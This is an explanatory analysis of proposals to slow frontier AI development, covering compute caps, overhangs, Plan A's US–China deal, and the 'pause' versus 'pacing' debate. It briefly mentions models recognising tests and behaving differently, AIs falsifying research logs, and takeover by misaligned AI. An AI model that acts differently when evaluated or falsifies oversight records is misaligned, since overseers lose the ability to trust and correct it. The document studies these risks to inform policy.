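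Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the next such change could also come from small experiments. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and expects a different approach, closer to how human brains learn, to replace them. He thinks a small group might need relatively little research and compute to get from its first promising results to something extremely dangerous. If he is right, limits on the largest companies would slow research on language models rather than the research that leads to superintelligence.

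However, Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that people in the industry report many ideas working in small experiments and then failing in larger ones. A small group might therefore have several promising methods and no way to tell which was the breakthrough. This objection is weaker if the new approach works extremely well on a few chips, the possibility Byrnes has in mind. The Transformer shows that small experiments can produce a major advance, but turning that advance into today's AI took years of larger training runs.

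### Whether AI researchers could replace missing experiments

A company short of chips could try to compensate by choosing its experiments more carefully. Human researchers can do a limited amount of this work, but AI could add an enormous amount of research labour. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute. If it is below 1, the lack of compute eventually limits progress, however much labour is added.

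Whitfill and Wu (2025) got two opposite answers when they tried to estimate this number in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

| What researchers need | Estimated elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
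| A quantity of compute | 2.58 | Labour can replace compute easily |
| A number of experiments near the size of frontier models | −0.10, in effect zero | Labour can't replace experiments at all |

The answers differ because frontier models have grown so much. Compute has become far cheaper per unit, but an experiment near frontier size has become more expensive. The second version seems closer to how large companies test ideas, but its data are worse. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the result, but a ratio that changed over time could make it badly wrong.

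Even if compute does limit progress, the limit may be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a formula in which an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress by at most about 30 times on the same chips. When compute and labour have equal weight, that formula gives

greatest speed-up = 0.5^(1/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that describes how badly one input replaces the other. If ρ is −0.2, the greatest speed-up is 32 times, enough to fit a year of progress into less than two weeks. If ρ is −1, it is only 2 times. A compute bottleneck could therefore mean a huge acceleration that eventually stops or hardly any acceleration at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a newer model of an explosion on fixed hardware, doesn't settle this because it leaves out the compute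 needed for experiments.

AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that abundant AI labour could learn much more from limited compute by choosing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and catching subtle bugs. They guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, but they were very unsure.

Early tests have found smaller effects. *TasteVal* (2026) made an AI researcher keep thinking while its experiments ran instead of waiting for the results. It became about 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but its total cost rose by 53%. The true efficiency figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements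 cheaply, but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars. Human researchers' returns fell much more slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more compute or staff. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain as the company's models improved by 16 points, which comes to about 9% a point, and the reported gain is probably too high. If these figures are right, algorithmic progress would gradually slow if compute stopped growing today. However, the return from each point seems to be rising, so freezing compute a year or two from now might not slow progress.

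The substitution question may matter less than it seems for a cap on research compute, because AI researchers also run on chips. If the cap counts their compute, a tenfold cut leaves a company with a tenth of the experiments and a tenth of the AI researchers, so it can't make up for the loss of one with more of the other. Once AI does nearly all the research, the power in the formula could therefore approach 1. It would stay lower to the extent that AI researchers duplicate each other's work, since losing some of them would then slow progress little. *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, which models a tenfold cut, says the real slowdown would probably be somewhat larger than its estimate, because some advances may force researchers to restart their experiments from scratch.

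This makes a cap more useful late, when supporters most want it to work. It also makes the definition of research compute important. If a company could count the compute its AI researchers use as ordinary customer use, the cap would limit its experiments but not the AI labour that might replace them.

### What officials could notice

Laws against particular kinds of research depend on officials recognising that research. One reader of Plan A doubted that they could, and imagined an Indian company hiding a valuable training method in a vague paper. In the story, the American agency has only 200 staff and can't easily double in size more than once a year. It is also dealing with complaints about biased models and about a floating data centre that harms fish.

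This reader thought regulators could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two. A tenfold cut in compute would have the same effect if the rate of progress scales with compute to the power of 0.3. The reader expected much of the regulatory slowdown to come from bureaucracy, and thought the companies most willing to bend the rules would gain an advantage. Chips seemed easier to govern because they are physical objects.

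The twofold figure is a guess about Plan A, under which research continues and officials try to steer it. A ban on whole areas of research could have a larger effect. Scher informally estimates that making frontier AI research a crime would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its former level, since most people obey the law and investors would leave. If the rate of progress scaled with the square root of total effort, progress would become 3 to 10 times slower. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it depends on people believing that governments would enforce the law.

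Enforcement would be difficult. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 H100s in the world, and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Among 28 ways of checking compliance, he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be best at finding hidden projects. The draft treaty would also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. This wouldn't stop a secret laboratory from discovering a new method, but it would keep the laboratory from using it on the world's largest clusters.

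Testing models for unexplained improvements is an unreliable answer to the Indian example, because researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities accurately from its compute and methods, so they often can't say which improvements need explaining. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave differently. Scher thinks a surprising score could justify an investigation but couldn't prove that anyone had broken the rules. Officials would also need access to the model, which a secret project wouldn't give them.

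Automating AI research would make limits on it harder to enforce in some ways. A project that uses AI systems to do research needs few human researchers, so fewer people might report it. Anyone with enough chips can also copy those systems. But governments could see everything that AI systems do on monitored chips, and this would raise much weaker legal and moral objections than constant surveillance of human scientists.

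Even limits on chips become harder to enforce as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a single consumer graphics card might one day be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. How long governments have before that happens depends partly on how much the limits slow research.

### An experiment that could measure the effect

An AI company could measure the power directly by randomly assigning different amounts of compute to similar research teams. Ho and Whitfill propose an experiment of this kind. For example, some teams might get their usual amount for six months while others get a tenth of it. The company would then test the methods each team found in training runs of equal size. If teams with a tenth of the compute made half as much progress, the power would be about 0.3. If they made a tenth as much, it would be 1. These results differ enough that even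 a rough experiment might distinguish them.

Varying the number of researchers as well would show how easily labour replaces compute. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI systems in place of human researchers. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or twice as much of both. Their answers would be opinions, but better informed than most current guesses. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. There is currently no public data on the share spent on AI agents.

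A six-month trial could understate how much a limit on everyone's compute would slow progress, because teams with little compute could borrow ideas from colleagues with more. It also wouldn't show how researchers adapt to a limit they expect to last for years. The company would have to repeat the experiment as AI took over more of the research, because the power could be quite different by then.

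## Whether a slowdown stores up faster progress for later

Under a limit on how capable AI may be, engineers can still design better chips and researchers can still find better training methods. While companies can't use these improvements to build stronger models, the improvements accumulate as unused potential, called an overhang. If the limit ends, companies can quickly put them to use. AI might then improve faster than it would have without the limit, perhaps just when people most need time.

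### How an overhang builds up

Suppose a government bans models more capable than today's for six months but allows research to continue. If training compute keeps growing 5-fold each year and methods become 10 times as efficient each year, the effective compute a company could put into one model grows about 7-fold during the ban. When the ban ends, the company can skip the intermediate models and train one that uses the whole gain. Felipe Calero adds in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that investors might fund an even bigger training run, since their money would buy more capability.

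AI probably wouldn't catch up completely after a longer ban, because banning large training runs would slow research too. A cap on research compute slows the search for methods more directly, so it should leave a smaller overhang. A ceiling that rises over time lets companies use up part of the overhang as they go.

An overhang makes the limit harder to enforce even while it is in force. As forbidden models get cheaper to train, more companies and countries can afford to break the rules. They also gain more by doing so, because the best model they could build is further above the limit. Eventually a government would have to raise the limit or restrict chips and research as well, which Calero thinks would be very costly.

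### Shifting the curve or stretching it

Extra time is more useful at some stages than at others. Calero calls the range of capability where preparation does the most good a "critical window". For alignment, it might open when models can help with the research and resemble dangerous ones closely enough for researchers to learn from them. For unemployment, it might open when the first workers lose their jobs and voters start demanding help.

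A slowdown can shift the capability curve, delaying every later level by the same amount of time, or stretch it, so that AI takes longer to pass through a critical window of capability levels. For example, if AI improved by 1 point a month on some scale, and the window ran from 24 to 36 points above today's level, AI would enter the window in 24 months and take 12 months to pass through it.

| What happens | AI enters the window | AI leaves the window | Time inside |
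|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | month 24 | month 36 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause now, then the old pace | month 30 | month 42 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause now, then 20% faster | month 26 | month 36 | 10 months |
| Half speed from month 18 | month 30 | month 54 | 24 months |

If AI returns to its old pace after the pause, people get six more months before the window but no extra time inside it. If the overhang makes AI improve 20% faster afterwards, they lose two months inside it. Calero expects the extra speed to wear off eventually, so a pause long before the window would make little difference either way. Half speed from month 18 delays the window by the same six months as the pause, and also doubles the time inside it, but only if the limit stays in place until AI leaves the window. A government that lifted the limit in month 30 would release the overhang at the worst moment, just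 as AI entered the window.

Nobody knows exactly when the window is. Calero objects on these grounds to the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter requested in 2023. But if Amodei is right that researchers can learn a lot from today's models, AI may already be in the window for alignment, and a six-month pause now would add six useful months.

An early slowdown can also waste effort. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives the hypothetical example of researchers who spend a long slowdown working on AI safety before the Transformer's invention, then have to throw most of that work away. Such a slowdown could leave the world worse off if it used up political support, or a country's lead, needed later.

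More time in the window isn't always good either, because it gives thieves longer to steal a model's weights and less careful developers longer to catch up. Even so, Calero accepts that a full pause could be right if danger might arrive suddenly and without warning, or if preparation would take a very long time.

### Davidson's objection to Plan A

Plan A slows AI progress for about a decade but lets the number of chips keep growing. In July 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought compared these chips to "dry tinder" that people pile up inside a city after stopping a fire at the gates. If the deal between the United States and China collapsed, an intelligence explosion would run on far more compute than if the two countries had never made a deal.

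Under the plan, governments hold software back from about 2030. Davidson calculates from the AI Futures Project's own figures that total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an explosion about 5 times faster, so

speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases in compute)

This gives a factor of 25 in 2033, after two tenfold increases, and about 600 in 2040, after four. The table shows how long an explosion would last if it would have taken a year with 2030 chips. The second row uses a lower factor of 2.5, from another forecasting model's assumption about research effort.

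| Speed-up from 10 times the compute | If the deal fails in 2033 | If the deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | about 2 weeks | about 14 hours |
| 2.5 times | about 2 months | about 9 days |

One reader of Forethought's post on LessWrong doubted that anyone could fit a year of progress into a day. If researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's result, more chips won't shorten the wait. This is a good reason not to take the 14 hours literally, but even two months would leave governments very little time to react. Kokotajlo accepts most of the argument. He told 80,000 Hours that if superintelligence was a year away in 2029, it might be only a month away in 2033.

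Software would add to the danger because companies would have to publish methods that governments had banned as too dangerous, and a cheater could start using them immediately. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to cheat. Fear that another would cheat first might give each of them a reason to do so before the others.

How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the plan could create the danger it was supposed to prevent.

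### Whether countries would destroy their chips

Plan A proposes to address this problem through mutually assured compute destruction. If the deal fails, each side destroys or disables the data centres the other has built since the deal began.

The chips could need regular coded messages from the rival government and stop working without them. The backup is to build in countries such as Mongolia and Canada, where the owners would presumably destroy the chips before letting a rival seize them. Each side would keep an agreed reserve of chips, roughly in proportion to what it had before the deal, so neither would end up with nothing.

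Davidson doubts that this would happen fast enough. If inspectors took several days to notice cheating, the cheater might already have superintelligence, or have copied its models and methods to a safe place. It could also have secretly disabled the kill switches and sent troops to guard its data centres. Kokotajlo answers that the plan's research transparency would speed up detection. Public logs would show what each research data centre was doing in real time, so rival companies and governments could raise the alarm much sooner than an auditor who visited once a month. This works only if the logs are accurate, and a cheater could have millions of expert-level AIs trying to falsify them.

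Davidson worries most that nobody would actually destroy the data centres. A country deciding whether to retaliate against a nuclear attack has already lost its cities. If the United States broke the AI deal, China's economy would still be intact, and China would lose its own data centres by destroying the American ones. It would also fall further behind, because the United States holds most of the reserve chips. Under Plan A, China has about 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%, but China has 8% of the reserve chips and the United States has 80%. If only the reserve chips survived, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

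Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough either, because robots and chip factories could quickly replace them. The two sides would have to destroy the robots and factories too, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia's lobbying got US export controls on its chips removed, and he expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

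Kokotajlo thinks destroying another country's chips should have serious consequences for the government that does it, because governments would otherwise threaten to do it over tariffs. They would then do it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival gaining total control. He admits that this could also deter governments from stopping a project they aren't convinced is safe. In his example, a new American president favours AI, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and US companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck their economies, so they let the United States go ahead.

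Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present race, since people would have had several more years to prepare and to examine the companies' arguments. But his reply depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and he says his biggest worry about the plan is that regulators won't. The same mistake would leave less time to correct it in 2033 than in 2029, because there would be 100 times as much compute.

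As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could ruin the world economy. Governments would also have to trust AI with that decision before anyone had fully solved alignment.

### Fewer chips and weaker demand

It would be simpler not to build the chips and to rely on software instead, as Davidson suggests. If such a deal failed, countries could race to build data centres again, but construction would take time, whereas under Plan A the data centres would already exist.

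Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with Davidson's version, although he still prefers Plan A. Plan A is more dangerous if the deal collapses and the chips survive, while Davidson's version is more dangerous if the deal holds but companies invent something that people can't control.

Another LessWrong reader gave a different reason to limit chips. The reader doubts that language models will cause an intelligence explosion, because they can learn difficult new skills only through slow retraining. But companies are buying an enormous number of chips for these models, and a better kind of AI could use those chips as soon as someone invented it. If so, the chips are the main danger with or without a deal.

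An overhang may also stop growing by itself. Calero points out that chips improve partly because manufacturers learn from making more of them and spread their costs over larger orders. If a cap on research compute lasted five years, AI would improve more slowly, so companies might order fewer chips, and chip technology would advance more slowly too. A six-month pause would be too short to have this effect.

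Calero isn't confident about the effect, which depends on how much demand would fall. Some proposals would keep demand high. For example, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares for customers would move compute out of research without reducing the total. Under Plan A, weaker demand would hardly help, because the plan deliberately keeps increasing the supply of chips, and they sell in a booming economy.

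### How long a deal might last

Eli Lifland, one of Plan A's authors, estimates a roughly 35 to 40% chance that an international slowdown or pause would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years, which is 8 to 10% a year. He thinks each outcome accounts for about half of that chance, and that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Another author cites an estimate from within the group that a deal has about a 50% chance of failing within ten years. Together, the two figures imply that a deal that survives its first five years has about a 20% chance of failing in the next five. The table uses the middle of Lifland's range and compares a constant yearly risk with one that falls after year five to match the ten-year estimate.

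| Years since the deal began | Still working, if the risk stays constant | Still working, if the risk falls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 62% | 62% |
| 10 | 39% | 50% |
| 20 | 15% | 32% |

*Plan A by AI 2040* gives a reason to expect the risk to fall. AI should get much better at enforcing agreements, and if reliable lie detection becomes possible, a government that refuses to take the test will need an excuse. But as the overhang grows, each side has more to gain by leaving the agreement.

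The history of arms control doesn't settle the matter. START and New START together lasted a few decades, as Alexander notes in *Introducing Plan A*. But Chatham House's *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) describes how rising tensions since the early 2000s ended such agreements, while some strategists came to see treaties on missiles and missile defence as too constraining. Leaders could easily find an AI deal too constraining if it kept them from using a huge stock of chips.

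If Lifland is roughly right, a plan that needs 20 years will probably fail before it finishes, so the most valuable work should be done early in a slowdown. He therefore prefers Plan A, which uses increasingly capable AI for alignment research from the start, to a halt of several years. If deals almost never failed, he would consider the two about equally good and might favour the halt. Even then, he would want to reach superintelligence eventually, probably within 30 to 100 years. One critic of Plan A replied that moving closer to dangerous AI might weaken a deal, because "no new models" is an obvious place to stop and later limits are easier to argue about.

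The same odds make Davidson's objection more serious. There would be about a one in four chance that the deal had dissolved or become badly impaired by 2033, when compute would already have grown 100-fold. Whether the plan is still worth trying depends on how people rate their chances without it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% if countries carry out the ten-year plan well, 50% if they only impose harsh compute caps for ten years, and 20% if nobody slows down. If half of all Plan A deals failed and every failure ended in disaster, the chance would still be about 48%, more than double the chance without a slowdown. But at that failure rate, someone who already expected a great future with 90% probability should support the plan only if a failed deal would still leave at least an 85% chance of one.

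## Whether one country can slow down alone

The United States and China have no agreement to slow AI down, so a speed limit that started soon would probably bind only American companies. Opponents argue that China would then take the lead. How likely this is depends on how far behind Chinese companies are and how fast they could advance with less American work to learn from.

### How far behind Chinese models are

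According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Government testers give similar figures. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, that gap was 6 to 10 months.

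Reports from the autumn differ on whether Chinese models are catching up with US ones. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came within 3 points of the best US model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Park (2026) in South Korea's Electronic Times. The same month, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

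A gap of 3% and a gap of seven months can both be right, because a small difference in scores may take months to close. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that the number of months also depends on the method. Suppose the best US models scored 150 in January and 160 in July, and a Chinese model scores 155 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind when compared with the January model, but three months behind when compared with the July model. A trend line through the US scores reaches 155 in April, which makes the gap six months. scaling01 prefers trend lines, although they can hide a sudden change.

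Epoch AI's data give two different estimates of how far the best open-weight models trail closed ones. Since January the gap has averaged four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index. But at the recent rate of about 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

The gap also varies by task. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testers had an earlier Moonshot model attack a simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5. These comparisons mostly use released models, so they can miss better unreleased ones.

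### How long the United States could slow down

In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States had a raw lead of about 4 to 8 months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The group argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered. If both countries now advance at the same speed, then by these estimates Chinese companies would slow to between a third and two-thirds of that speed without new American work to learn from. Nobody has observed such a slowdown, because Chinese companies have always had new American work to learn from.

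If 1 stands for today's speed, then

months until China draws level = lead in months ÷ (China's speed − US speed)

The table assumes a six-month lead. In the first two rows, Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. In the last two, it doesn't.

| US speed | China's speed | China draws level after | US progress delayed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Half | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 24 months | 12 months |
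| Stopped | Full | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half | Full | 12 months | 6 months |

The United States could therefore gain about a year if China depends on American work and about six months if it doesn't, whether American companies stop or only slow down. By this arithmetic, the two-month delay Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day waiting period would use up one or two months of the lead. A cap on research compute that delayed AI by a year would use up all of it. So the objection is weak against the waiting periods Amodei proposes but strong against a domestic pause of several years.

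The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close to catching up. But officials would have to know how capable China's best unreleased models were, and American companies would need time to restart. The group also hopes China would adopt its own limits, because China also wants AI development to be safe.

Even a short delay could be valuable. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects Lifland's estimates of what would happen if the United States tried different policies starting in early 2029.

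| Policy | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% |
| Domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% |
| Verified deal with China | about 6 years | 72% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. If they are roughly right, domestic regulation gains 20 percentage points with only six extra months, though the policies also differ in other ways. A government that could not reach a deal with China would still have good reason to regulate its own companies.

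### Whether slowing down could protect the lead

A lead in AI does little good if a rival can steal the models. The AI Futures Project says that US companies are far from able to keep out a foreign government's hackers, so China might get a superhuman model soon after an American company trained it. If the United States slowed down while rapidly improving security, it could end up further ahead when the lead matters most.

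Suppose a US company has a six-month lead over China. If it finishes a very dangerous model in January and Chinese spies steal it in February, its lead shrinks to one month. If the company instead takes six months longer and secures its systems, it finishes in July. Assuming that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, China gains three months on the company during the delay, which leaves the company with a three-month lead instead of a one-month lead.

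The same example shows how the argument could be wrong. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, the six-month delay uses up the whole lead. If the security work takes three years, spies steal the model anyway. And if the company could have secured its systems just as quickly without slowing down, it gives up part of its lead without improving security. Protecting the weights doesn't stop employees from taking ideas to a new job. Anthropic's six-week training delay is partly meant to improve security, but outsiders can't yet tell how much harder its models have become to steal.

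### The same problem between companies

The company employees who signed July's open letter wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. The invented scores below show how good each result is for one company.

| | Competitor waits | Competitor races |
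|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the competitor does, the company scores one point more by racing. The competitor reasons the same way, so both race and each scores 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had waited.

This assumes that a company benefits from winning the race. If it might lose control of its own model, the payoff for racing alone could be 2 instead of 4. Each company would then prefer to wait as long as it trusted the other to wait, and embedded evaluators could help build that trust. Executives who take the danger seriously should therefore find it easier to cooperate than in the usual version of the dilemma.

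The AI Futures Project suggests that companies could also promise to keep risk, as judged by outside assessors, below a certain limit, and lower that limit step by step as competitors did the same. The group calls this very fragile, because any leading company could go back to racing.

Competition law is another obstacle. In the United States, the Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors that limit trade. A promise by rival companies to hold back better products could look like such an agreement, even if they made it for safety reasons. Congress could solve this by requiring the delay or exempting such promises from the Act.

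This helps explain why company leaders keep appealing to the US government. Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed with White House officials the need to slow development, and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' letter. But asking for a law is much easier than slowing down, so such requests are weak evidence of what a company would give up.

### Secret projects under an agreement

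If the United States and China agreed to slow down, either could hide some chips and carry on in secret. *Introducing Plan A* says inspectors would miss 1.5% of chips. Hamamoto points out that this is slightly more than in the scenario itself, where each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. Large owners first declare their chips, and within a year inspectors account for every company with the equivalent of more than about 2,800 H100s. About 1% of sales remain untraceable, mainly because of smuggling and discarded chips, and satellite images help find half of those.

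In the AI Futures Project's discussion thread, one baffled reader asked why a secret Chinese project would need more than ten years to do one year's work and become a serious threat, especially when nearly all research would be public. The deal begins about a year before companies would otherwise have built superintelligence, yet the project doesn't succeed until about 2044.

One author replied that the project would have too few chips. In the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. According to the comments on Mowshowitz's post about the plan, the project has about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

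The table gives rough estimates of how long a secret project would need to do one year of a leading company's work, based on the formula that relates the pace of research to compute.

| Power in the formula | With 30 times less compute | With 6 times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 4 years | about 2 years |
| 0.67 | about 10 years | about 3 years |
| 1 | 30 years | 6 years |

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.67 gives about a decade, close to the authors' figure. But the power could easily be lower, and the calculation leaves out the help the project would get from published research, so the reader's doubt is reasonable. The project's chips would wear out, though, which would slow it down.

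The last column shows what would happen if China hid five times as many chips as the authors assume. Past smuggling suggests outsiders could miss this many. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents entered China illegally by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of the country's compute. Indictments and news investigations pointed to only about 300,000.

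The Chinese government may know about these chips, and it would have to declare them under a deal. But American inspectors would struggle to check the declaration without knowing the true total, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes as an open question.

*Additional research for Plan A* puts the chance that a secret project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at about 10%, far below its estimate of a roughly 50% chance that the deal fails by then. The team members had different intuitions about secret projects, and they describe their uncertainty as substantial.

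The same reader also worried that the United States would lose its lead. During a pause, Chinese companies could catch up to the shared limit, and publishing all research would keep anyone from getting ahead again. If the deal then collapsed, dozens of companies might be close to superintelligence instead of one or two. An author answered that by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring would make everyone very confident that no secret project existed, but that doesn't help if the deal collapses earlier.

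### What the two governments have agreed

ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that the U.S. and Chinese governments have both expressed concern about AI's risks. After a summit that month, the United States announced regular talks with China about AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but didn't say what these would be. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, according to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control".

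The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. None of these announcements, as reported, limits how fast either country may develop AI or lets either inspect the other's chips.

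## How the words pause, slowdown, pacing and speed limit are received

In 2023, people who wanted AI to develop more slowly asked for a "pause". By July 2026, most of them preferred to talk about "pacing". Supporters think the new word lets more people agree, while some critics think it hides how little the companies have promised. Letters, headlines and official statements show who used which word and who objected. The words' effect on public opinion is much less clear, because pollsters have hardly tested it.

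### The 2023 request for a pause

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any more powerful system. The request had a starting time, a minimum length and a threshold, so outsiders could more or less tell whether a lab had complied.

Others soon reworded the open letter's request. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, described a request to "immediately halt" training. Fortune (2023) wrote of a pause and a moratorium, but its article's web address contains the words "6 month ban". "Ban" changes the meaning most because it suggests a legal prohibition, whereas the letter called on the labs themselves to stop.

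The letter had over 1,100 signatures within a week and eventually more than 30,000, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It didn't produce a pause. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had never expected it to stop the companies, which he thought were stuck in a "race to the bottom".

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, judges it by its effect on public debate, writing in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that it "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". That claim is hard to check because ChatGPT had already made AI a major topic a few months earlier.

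On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one. About 69% supported it and 13% opposed it, so the word "pause" didn't deter most of them. Amodei thought the 2023 proposals came too early, and the word was not his main complaint about them.

### What the pacing letter asked for

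The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, want the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier". They write that society "may need the option to buy time". The statement has no date, rate or threshold, and it doesn't commit any company to slowing down.

The open letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early count, which found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. They also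 don't show how many of the other employees disagreed and how many just hadn't signed.

The signatories didn't all want the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must "coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

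The letter would probably have lost Sawyer's support if it had demanded a slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks one of its cleverest features was that people could sign it without deciding whether the time to slow down had come. He also praises the signatories for choosing the word "pacing" over "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown".

Nate Soares of MIRI accused them of "softpedaling". He thinks the phrase "address emerging risks" lets the public imagine problems like today's security breaches, when some signatories mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the letter is ambiguous but thinks that was the right choice. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that many employees want governments to prepare, but not of how many want to slow down now.

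Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic said its research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI if progress became fast enough "at some point in the future". Meta was divided. Its chief scientist signed the letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

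Headlines made the request sound more immediate than it was. The headline of Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, says the workers want help "building an AI slowdown plan", and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* uses similar words. Neither is really wrong, because a tool for pacing AI would be a way to slow it. But someone who read only the headlines could easily have missed that the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Both articles explain this, and Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause".

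Critics still objected. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote "They could just stop" about the company leaders who had signed.

### One plan, two descriptions

Axios summed up Plan A as "slow everything down". Semafor called it "a temporary pause of frontier AI research" that would last a couple of years.

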